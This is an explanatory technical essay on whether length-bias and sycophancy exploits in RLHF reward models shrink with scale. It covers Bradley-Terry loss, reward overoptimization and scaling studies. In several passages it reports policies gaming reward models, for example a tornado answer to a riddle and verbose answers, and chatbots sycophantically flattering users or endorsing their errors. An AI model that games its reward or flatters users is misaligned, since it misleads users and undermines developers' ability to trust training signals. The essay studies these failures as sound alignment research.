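# Do length and sycophancy exploits in reward models shrink with scale?

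## How reward models learn from comparisons, and how they are exploited

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers as a stand-in for human approval. Developers train it on comparisons in which someone has said which of two answers is better, then use its scores to train a chatbot or to choose among the chatbot's answers. Training a chatbot this way is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It spares developers from having to write down what a good answer is. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origin to problems that are hard to specify in advance.

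A reward model trained on comparisons can learn to reward features that merely correlate with people's choices, such as an answer's length or its agreement with the user. Whether these features affect the score less as reward models and datasets grow depends on how the model learned to reward them.

### What the data contain

A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two or more answers and a label marking the one a rater preferred. The raters differ between datasets. For HH-RLHF, an early public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, who usually compare answers from two different models. Community Alignment has annotators in five countries choose among four answers, to record diverse values. *From Preference Data to Personalization*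 (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compares all three and argues that the measured preference depends partly on who the raters are and what they are told to judge.

Some labels come from people who didn't know their ratings would train a model. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. They paired two replies to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. Other labels come from language models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness.

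A comparison label records which answer a rater chose, but not why. If one rater picks the longer answer because it contains a step that the shorter one left out, and another picks it because it looks thorough, both choices produce the same label.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. Each answer gets a weight $e^{r}$, and the probability that a rater prefers it is its share of the total weight:

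$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them, and a single score means little on its own.

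To build the model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

and training lowers its average over the dataset. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Confident mistakes are expensive, and this keeps the model from simply pushing every chosen answer as far ahead as it will go. Suppose raters prefer one kind of answer over another in seven cases out of ten. The average loss is then lowest when the model predicts 70%. Given enough data and a strong enough network, the scores come to reproduce how often raters choose each kind of answer, for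 good reasons or bad.

Real datasets have far too few comparisons to score each answer separately. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) illustrates this by comparing reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, which uses the same equation to rank whole chatbots. The Arena had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, or about 26,000 appearances for each. In reward modelling, $N$ answers typically enter $N/2$ comparisons, so each answer appears only once. The network therefore has to rely on features of the text that recur across many pairs, and it will tend to find the easy ones first. Length is one of these, since every answer has a length and a network can detect it without modelling the content. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on an easy feature that correlates with quality instead of on quality itself.

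### Training against the score, and selecting by it

The language model whose answers the developer wants to improve is called the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle repeats many times. Left to run freely, it would carry the policy toward strange text on which the scores mean nothing, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty:

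$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The policy in training is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually the policy at the start of training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over answers sampled from $\pi$, of the log of the ratio between the probability $\pi$ gives an answer and the probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives it. The divergence is zero when the two models match, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes it. According to *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), this penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing into one high-scoring answer.

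This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy is the starting model with each answer's probability reweighted by its score. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.1 points multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e$, about 2.7, whether the lead came from a correct proof or from three extra paragraphs.

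In best-of-N sampling, the developer samples $N$ answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters. A larger $N$ means stronger selection, but the distance from the starting model grows slowly. Under the standard formula, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 at $N = 16$ and 5.9 at $N = 1000$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence to achieve a similar gain. Two methods with the same KL divergence can therefore differ in how strongly they optimize against the reward model.

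Overoptimization is the point in either process at which further optimization keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality the developer wants levels off and then falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task, because an overoptimized policy has become better at the task it was trained on, which was to get a high score from the reward model.

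An exploit is a feature of answers that raises the learned reward without raising the quality the developer wants. Some exploits are obvious glitches. Lambert mentions rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that raised the score when repeated. Length and agreement are harder to catch, because good answers are often long or agree with the user too.

### Length bias and sycophancy

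Length bias is a reward difference caused by the length of an answer when its quality is held fixed. It can favor short or long answers, though the usual complaint is that it favors long ones. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a user asks for a sentence that applies the saying "a stitch in time saves nine". Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote 18 words about a brother who quotes the saying and never puts off repairs. Afterwards, it wrote 31 words about fixing a car promptly, with the saying added as a second sentence. The second answer, if anything, follows the request less closely. A reward model that scores it higher because of the extra words has a length bias.

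A correlation between reward and length does not by itself establish length bias, because longer answers can be better. Lambert compares two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence of tips on bedtime, caffeine and a dark room. The other is a full plan that also covers what to do when lying awake and when to see a clinician. Some readers would prefer the sentence, but the plan contains more help, and a rater may choose it for that reason rather than for its length. Shen and colleagues report a strong correlation between reward and length across 4,000 answers, and part of it could be there because the longer answers were better. Measuring length bias as defined requires comparing answers of equal quality, which is hard to arrange because adding text usually adds some content as well.

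Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which an answer endorses users' beliefs, wishes or self-image when it should correct them, add a caveat or maintain its position. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives a short example in which a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5. A sycophantic answer confirms this, while a good one says the result is 6. If the user had written 6, confirming it would have been correct, which the paper calls genuine agreement. Sycophancy also includes flattery, for which an April 2025 update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o became notorious. In an exchange that Lambert reprints, a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this incredibly powerful.

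A chatbot can endorse a user's mistake without stating it. Sharma and colleagues asked chatbots to analyse famous poems that the prompt credited to the wrong poet. A chatbot that discusses John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath has endorsed the error, even if it can name the right poet when asked. Warmth toward a user, however, may be harmless. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that an answer is sycophantic only if three conditions all hold: the user gives a cue that invites alignment, the answer moves toward that cue, and accuracy or independent judgment suffers as a result. An answer that acknowledges a user's distress and then gives sound advice meets only the first two, so it may be appropriate empathy.

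Length exploits are therefore easier to measure than sycophancy. Software can count words, but recognising sycophancy requires knowing whether the user was right, and users say many things that are neither true nor false in any simple way. The automated grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built has separate labels for contested claims, claims grounded in faith or values, and personal experiences that no outsider can check. A study that counts all agreement as sycophancy will overstate the problem, perhaps badly.

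### Estimation error and rater bias

There are two explanations for why a reward model gives too much reward for length or agreement. One is estimation error, where the model had too few comparisons, or too weak a network, to distinguish quality from easily learned features that correlate with it. The other is rater bias, where the people or systems labeling the comparisons chose long or agreeable answers more often than the developer would have wanted, and the model learned this preference correctly.

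Lambert calls it an open question which type of training error produces failures like sycophancy. He lists approximation error (the network cannot fit the preferences) separately from estimation error in the narrow sense, but a developer with a labelling budget can treat them together, because larger models and larger datasets are the remedy for both. They don't remove rater bias, since a developer who buys ten times as many labels from the same raters, under the same instructions, gets a more precise estimate of the same bias. The money would be better spent on different instructions, on raters who can check facts, or on correcting the scores after training. On sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues write that collecting more human feedback would improve the reward model if humans prefer truthful answers.

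Developers commonly test a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out of training, but this does not settle which case a developer is in, because the same raters labelled those comparisons. If the raters prefer long answers, a model that has learned this preference will score higher on the test. Shen and colleagues warn that a reward model can look nearly perfect on such a test while missing what people actually want. They name annotators' preference for longer text as one possible source of length bias, and they also describe length as a shortcut. Both explanations can be true at once, in which case more data would remove only part of the bias.

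### Three things called scale

Claims that a problem "goes away with scale" are hard to assess without knowing what was scaled, which may be the number of comparisons in the preference dataset, the size of the reward model, or the size of the policy.

Gao and colleagues varied reward model size, the amount of data and policy size one at a time. To do this cheaply, they replaced human raters with a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model that supplied all the labels. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons, then varied the amount of data for a 12-million-parameter reward model, and finally compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters optimized against the same reward model. Wang and colleagues used real votes and covered a much larger range of data and reward model sizes, up to 15 million pairs and 72 billion parameters.

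Adding comparisons and enlarging the reward model both change the scores it assigns, and both can reduce estimation error, though not necessarily at the same rate. A small reward model may stop improving long before the data run out, and a large one may have too few comparisons to learn from. Using a larger policy doesn't change the score a given answer receives, so a reward model that favors length too much will still do so by the same amount. But the larger policy produces different answers, which may be better to begin with and may also include more persuasive mistakes.

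A newer chatbot often differs from its predecessor in all three respects and in its labelling instructions, so if it flatters users less, that alone is not enough to tell which change was responsible. The amount of optimization is a separate variable. Raising $N$ from 16 to 1,000, or lowering $\beta$, increases optimization against the same reward model without making anything larger.

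## What each explanation predicts as models and datasets grow

Estimation error shrinks as a developer adds comparisons and parameters, while rater bias remains. Plotting a reward model's length preference against scale should therefore help distinguish them. But both can be present at once, and other factors can bend or flatten the curve. Predicting its shape first requires working out what a reward model converges to as data accumulate.

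### Three sources of error

Write $r_{\text{int}}$ for the reward the developer intends, and $r_{\text{rater}}$ for the scores that best describe the raters' choices, with no limit on the data or the network. A network of a given size may be unable to produce those scores, so write $r_{\text{size}}$ for the best it can do with unlimited comparisons, and $\hat r$ for what it learns from the comparisons it actually gets. The error in the learned reward is then

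$$\hat r - r_{\text{int}} = \underbrace{(\hat r - r_{\text{size}})}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{size}} - r_{\text{rater}})}_{\text{capacity error}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{rater}} - r_{\text{int}})}_{\text{rater bias}}$$

Sampling error comes from which comparisons the developer happened to collect. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. An estimate of that rate has a standard error of about five percentage points with 100 such pairs and about half a point with 10,000.

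Capacity error arises when the network is too small, or too weakly pretrained, to detect what the raters were responding to, such as a proof's validity. It falls as model size increases. Neither more data nor a larger network reduces rater bias.

Estimation error in the broad sense consists of sampling error and capacity error. A larger network can fit more of the chance patterns in a fixed set of labels, so its sampling error may rise even as its capacity error falls.

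### The best description of the raters

Reward models are trained by maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982) gives the classical result for the case where no setting of the parameters is correct. Under regularity conditions, the fit still converges to the member of the model family closest in KL divergence to the distribution that produced the data.

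The Stanford statistics lecture *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) sketches the argument. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters with the highest average log-probability over the sample. As the sample grows, that average approaches its expected value, which equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model. The parameters that maximize the expected value therefore minimize the divergence. The fitted parameters scatter around those values in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the scatter takes four times as much data.

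For reward models, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the corresponding result directly. Let $p$ be the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B on some prompt, and let $\hat p = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$ be the model's prediction. Averaged over all the comparisons the developer might have drawn, the Bradley-Terry loss is

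$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + Z\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \hat p)\big]$$

where $C$ and $Z$ do not depend on the scores and $Z$ is positive. The divergence is zero only when $\hat p = p$, so training pushes every prediction toward the raters' actual rate of choice. The intended reward appears nowhere in the expression.

Some preferences can't be written as scores. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers reproduce all three choices, and a larger network would not help. Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of such preferences in a simulation with 16 items and a small two-layer network. In one condition, the preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In the other, they altered the preferences so that no scores could fit them exactly, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in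 predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 in the first condition and from 0.102 to 0.066 in the second. The learned scores approached the same target in both. The error left in the second condition came from the form of the model, not from biased raters, so the simulation illustrates an error floor but doesn't measure one caused by rater bias.

When no set of scores fits the raters' choices exactly, the scores that the reward model approaches as data grows also depend on which pairs the developer compares. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a three-item example in which the fitted scores rank B above A, even though raters who deliberated would put A first. More comparisons drawn in the same proportions would reproduce the wrong order.

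Economists call the limit of such a fit a pseudo-true value. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2024) quotes White's warning that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". In the setting the paper studies, the data can establish a minimum for how wrong a model is, but generally not a maximum. Similarly, held-out comparisons can show a developer that a reward model fits the raters poorly, but not that the raters themselves are biased.

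Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same reasoning to agreement. They ignore sampling and capacity error and consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They pair agreeing answers with correcting ones and average, over the pairs, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. When scores can represent the raters' preferences exactly, the learned reward favors agreement on average if and only if these mean log-odds are positive.

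The average log-odds can favor one kind of answer even when raters choose the other more often. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is unusually good. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine pairings and −4.60 in the tenth, which averages to about −0.09, so the learned reward favors correction on average, although a developer who only counted choices would have predicted that it favors agreement.

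Shapira and colleagues also allow for some misfit. If the model's predictions on these pairings are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, then a rater tilt toward agreement larger than $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$ guarantees that the reward favors agreement. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.22 in log-odds, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 56% of the time. Below that, error from limited capacity could hide or reverse the raters' preference.

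### Why chance alone does not favor length

If raters were indifferent to length, a finite dataset would still lean one way or the other by accident. About half of all such datasets would lean toward long answers and half toward short ones. If ten developers each collected their own comparisons, the probability that all ten datasets leaned toward length would be 1 in 1,024. (Ten reward models trained on the same public dataset share its accidents, so they count as one draw.)

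A preference for length that recurs across separately collected datasets therefore needs a cause that consistently favors longer answers. The two candidates are rater bias and shortcut learning, which does not require biased raters. Better answers tend to be longer, so a network that cannot judge quality well makes better predictions if it also uses length. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which studies a reward model trained on the public Skywork preference dataset, describes the model as exploiting surface cues that do predict the chosen answer in the data. A new sample from the same source would contain the same pattern.

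Although sampling noise has no preferred direction, too little data can still contribute to a systematic error by pushing the network toward features that are easy to learn, such as length.

The kind of training comparisons matters as well as their number. Pukdee and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error in learned score differences. The bound is inversely proportional to connectivity, their measure of how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter at test time. For a reward that is linear in a set of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. With two features, quality and length, each with variance 1 and correlation $c$, that eigenvalue is $1 - c$ up to a constant factor. Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.95 therefore makes the bound twelve times larger. When the better answer is almost always the longer one, comparisons contain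 little information about which feature the raters cared about, so a developer would need many more of them to find out.

### A worked example

Suppose raters value an answer at $q + wL$, where $q$ is its quality and $L$ its length. Both have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and their correlation is $c$. The developer wants the reward to be $q$ alone, so $w$ is the rater bias. The network can measure length exactly, but its estimate of quality is $q$ plus independent noise with variance $s$. With unlimited comparisons and a linear fit, the learned reward puts this weight on length:

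$$w + \frac{cs}{1 + s - c^2}$$

The weight on the quality estimate is $(1-c^2)/(1+s-c^2)$. Both weights follow from ordinary least squares. When the quality estimate is noisy, the fit gives it less weight, and because length also carries information about quality, some of that weight moves to length. The fraction in the formula for the length weight is this transferred weight, which is the part due to shortcut learning and is zero when either $s$ or $c$ is zero.

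Take $c = 0.4$. The table gives the weights for raters with a small length bias and for raters with none.

| Noise variance $s$ | Weight on quality estimate | Weight on length, $w = 0.1$ | Weight on length, $w = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.317 | 0.217 |
| 0.1 | 0.894 | 0.143 | 0.043 |
| 0.01 | 0.988 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

At $s = 1$, a rater bias of 0.1 becomes a learned weight of 0.317. This explanation predicts that as the network gets better at judging quality, the weight will fall toward the rater bias of 0.1 and level off there.

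If exploits are pure estimation error, then $w$ is zero and the weight falls to zero. If they are entirely inherited from the data, the network already measures quality well, $s$ is close to zero, and the curve is flat at $w$ from the start. A reward model that amplifies a small preference in its data has a positive $w$ and a large $s$, so its curve starts well above $w$ and falls toward it. The same formula produces all three curves, and a real reward model could lie anywhere between them.

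The noise in the example differs from sampling error, because it adds weight to length even when the fit assumes unlimited comparisons. Psychologists face the same problem when they control for something they measure badly. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the link between them. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, when 60% of the variance in those ratings is noise, leaves a spurious link in 92% of simulated samples of 120 days. Larger samples make the false finding more likely, because they make the estimate of the wrong coefficient more precise.

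More comparisons therefore help a reward model only if they reduce $s$. If the developer trains only the last layer, the network's internal features stay fixed, so more comparisons mostly won't reduce $s$, and the length weight will settle above the rater bias. If the developer trains the whole network, more comparisons can teach it what raters notice in a good answer, which lowers $s$. A larger pretrained network may start with a lower $s$ because it can already follow the proof or check the fact.

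A high correlation between length and quality makes the shortcut harder to remove. The transferred weight drops to half its maximum when $s$ equals $1 - c^2$, which is 0.84 for a correlation of 0.4 and 0.19 for a correlation of 0.9. The network therefore needs a much more accurate estimate of quality to reach the halfway point when the correlation is 0.9. At a correlation of exactly 1, length predicts quality perfectly, and any noise in the quality estimate moves the whole weight to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that preference data leave the reward underdetermined at any sample size, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters.

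The formula applies to sycophancy if $L$ stands for agreement with the user. Users are often right, so agreement correlates with quality, and a network that can't tell whether a claim is true can predict quality better by rewarding agreement. Raters can do the same. A rater who estimates quality with noise variance 0.5 and uses length or agreement to improve the estimate should give that feature a weight of about 0.15 at $c = 0.4$, even if they don't like long or agreeable answers for their own sake. From the developer's point of view, this weight is rater bias. The reward model learns it from the labels, and a larger reward model will keep it.

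Real reward models are more complicated. Raters may like extra length up to a point and dislike it beyond that, which a single weight can't express. Bradley-Terry training also fits probabilities instead of values, so noise in the quality estimate shrinks all the scores somewhat, and a better network will usually produce a wider spread of scores. Dividing the length weight by the quality weight removes most of this effect. In the example with $w = 0.1$, the ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.16 and then to 0.1, which is a steeper drop than in the length weight alone but to the same floor.

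### Misreading the curve

The length weight falls by 55%, from 0.317 to 0.143, between $s = 1$ and $s = 0.1$. The next two tenfold reductions in noise lower it only to 0.105 and then to just over 0.1. Extrapolating the 55% drop from the first two values would instead give 0.064 and 0.029, which would wrongly suggest that the weight approaches zero. A curve with a floor can look like one without a floor over the range a study covers, especially if the floor is low. A power law plus a constant has three unknowns, so a study needs at least three model sizes to fit it and a fourth to test the fit.

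A flat curve can mislead in the other direction. If a small network is stuck at $s = 1$, more comparisons leave its length weight at 0.317, and a developer who took this for the floor would overestimate the rater bias by a factor of three. Wang and colleagues found something like this saturation on questions with known answers. With extra data, their 1.5-billion-parameter model still failed to generalize on any of the six test sets, while their 72-billion-parameter model kept improving on all of them. Those tests measured accuracy, not length bias, but they show that a larger network can keep improving with more data where a smaller one plateaus. A plateau is better evidence of rater bias if it persists in a larger network.

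Comparing released reward models of different sizes is riskier still, because they usually differ in their training data as well. Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear layer on top of the same 8-billion-parameter language model four times, each time with 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. Accuracy on a common test set ranged from 74% to 82%. If the larger model in a series also has better data, some of the apparent effect of size may come from the raters, and a change of raters can also raise or lower the floor.

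What a study measures also matters, because the floor equals the rater bias only when the comparison holds quality fixed. In the worked example, the simple correlation between the learned score and length falls from 0.63 at $s = 1$ to 0.48 at $s = 0$. With no rater bias it would still end at 0.40, because good answers really are longer. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on a feature such as length as that feature's coefficient in the best linear approximation of the reward from a list of features. If the list omits quality, the coefficient on length partly reflects quality. The coefficient also depends on the set of answers used to compute it, as they point out, so two reward models that score by the same rule can have different coefficients if they are tested on different answers.

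### Yes-or-no predictions

Many studies record only which answer a reward model predicts will win, and this exaggerates small preferences. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model, one whose stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, gives the longer answer a 60% chance of winning each such pair, or a score lead of 0.41 points. These studies would record it as choosing the longer answer every time.

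Over 100 such pairs, the raters pick the longer answer 60 times and the model picks it 100 times. With the order of the answers balanced, the correlation between choice and length is 0.2 for the raters and 1 for the model. The model seems to severely exaggerate the raters' preference for length, although it has learned that preference exactly. Wang and colleagues compare yes-or-no predictions with raters' labels in this way, so a gap between the two in their results could come partly from rounding the model's probabilities.

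The rounding can also produce a downward trend. If raters with no length bias always choose the better answer, they might choose the longer one in 60 of 100 pairs. A calibrated network that can't judge quality at all would give the longer answer a 60% chance in every pair, and so pick it all 100 times. A network that can judge quality in a random half of the pairs would pick the longer answer 30 times in that half and 50 times in the other, for a total of 80. One that judges quality perfectly would pick it 60 times, the same as the raters. The excess over the raters' 60 therefore shrinks to zero as the network improves. But the otherwise equal pairs have no quality difference for a better network to find, so the excess there stays at 40 out of 100 at any scale.

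Averaging the predicted probabilities removes the effect of rounding but hides shortcut learning. In the example with unbiased raters, all three networks give the longer answer an average probability of 60%, including the one that relies only on length. To separate rounding from shortcut learning, a study would need to compare the model's probabilities with how often raters choose the longer answer, using pairs matched for quality. On those pairs, the length-only network would predict 60% for the longer answer, while unbiased raters would choose it half the time. If raters chose the longer answer in 60% of those pairs, the same prediction would be correct.

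## The view that the exploits are estimation error and shrink with scale

On this view, raters judge answers roughly as the developer would, and a reward model overvalues length or agreement because it has not yet learned to recognize what raters respond to. This is the case in the worked example where $w$ is zero or close to it. The evidence comes from experiments with simulated raters, which exclude rater bias by design, and from a study of 15 million comparisons built from human votes.

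### Exploitation without rater bias

Gao and colleagues used a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model to simulate human raters. They used its scores to label the comparisons and later to grade the results, so its score is the true reward by definition. They always labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the labels contained no random mistakes.

Policies still overoptimized the smaller reward models trained on these error-free labels, and true reward eventually fell. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter reward model scored "A sponge" highest among ten samples. Among a hundred, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest. The learned reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the true reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

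Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow simple curves. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true reward is then

$$R_{\text{BoN}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning respectively, each with its own fitted $a$ and $b$. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast true reward rises and $b$ how strongly the curve bends back down. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$. Halving $b$ while $a$ stays the same doubles the best attainable gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which the policy reaches it. Gao and colleagues settled on this curve using results up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

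Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Selecting for high learned reward then selects partly for noise, and only a fraction of the apparent gain is real:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction is one half when the two variances are equal. It is never negative, so noise of this kind lowers $a$ but never makes more optimization harmful.

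Gao and colleagues suggest another cause for the decline, using length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimization then pushes the policy to lengths at which this is no longer true. In other experiments with the same kind of prompts, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. Such a failure would raise $b$. This is an interpretation of the curves, since the scaling experiments don't report answer length, and any other feature that stops correlating with quality outside the training data would have the same effect.

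### Larger reward models

As the reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, $b$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of their size. Under reinforcement learning $a$ hardly changed, so almost all the benefit of a larger reward model came from the fall in $b$. If the interpretation is right, larger reward models are harder to exploit through features like length, even when the labels stay the same.

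A larger policy did not cancel this benefit. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers. But the two policies had almost the same gap between learned and true reward, and their true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar benefit in creative writing for generative reward models, which write out a verdict on a pair of answers instead of scoring each one. The researchers simulated a rater with a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had more votes. This simulated rater labeled story pairs for reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which supplied the preferences for training policies. The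 simulated rater then compared the policies' stories, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

A 4-billion-parameter policy had an average rating of 1467 over its run's five best checkpoints when the judge was the same size. The average rose to 1513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge, so enlarging the judge still helped when it was already larger than the policy. Across the full grid of runs, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, equivalent to a 69% win rate. These judges gave their verdicts directly. The pattern was less regular among judges that wrote out their reasoning first, where the 8-billion-parameter judge produced a higher rating (1488) than the 14-billion-parameter one (1437).

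Both studies support the claim that size helps, but they differ on whether a developer can track the improvement with a held-out test. Gao and colleagues expected two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons to be equally hard to exploit, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them, and found weak evidence for this. Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges agreed with the simulated rater on fixed story pairs more often than direct judges did at every size, yet the direct judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning judge also trained better policies at an earlier stage of its own training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than at a later stage, when it was 82.3%. The two types of judge were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference between them. Even so, a developer can't assume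 that lower held-out error means less exploitation.

### More comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. New comparisons helped much more than repeated ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on this task, and one pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.686. Four passes through the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. The reward models needed more information about the rater rather than more training steps, as we would expect if the exploits were estimation error.

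The fitted curve for reinforcement learning also implies a benefit from collecting comparisons in rounds. Suppose a developer splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and retrains the reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes $(d/k)(a - b\log(d/k))$, and the total exceeds the single-stage gain by $b\,d\log k$. The rounds reduce only the loss from $b$. Gao and colleagues derived this result but left testing it to later work.

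Earlier researchers found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their simulated rater has 70 billion parameters, and their reward models have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, sampled 600 answers to each from a small chatbot and paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest dataset has 600 comparisons from only two prompts, and the largest has 300,000 from all 1,000. They then ran best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts with $N$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average true reward each reward model achieved at any $N$.

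According to their formula, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the preference dataset. $K$ is the KL budget, the largest average divergence from the starting model that the developer allows. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit.

The formula contains the square root of a logarithm because the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean when $n$ is large. Best-of-N sampling picks from $N$ draws at a KL divergence $K$ of about $\log N$, so even a perfect reward model allows a gain of only about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The size of the dataset limits the gain in a similar way. In the theoretical model behind the formula, every answer's reward is independent of the others, so $M$ comparisons provide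 information about at most $2M$ answers. At most, the developer can pick the best of those that suit the prompt. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, the comparisons provide no more information for further optimization to use.

$\sqrt{\log M}$ grows very slowly. It rises from 2.53 at 600 comparisons to 3.55 at 300,000. A further tenfold increase, to 3 million, would add only 0.31, or 30% of what the 500-fold increase added. Doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, which would turn 600 comparisons into 130 billion.

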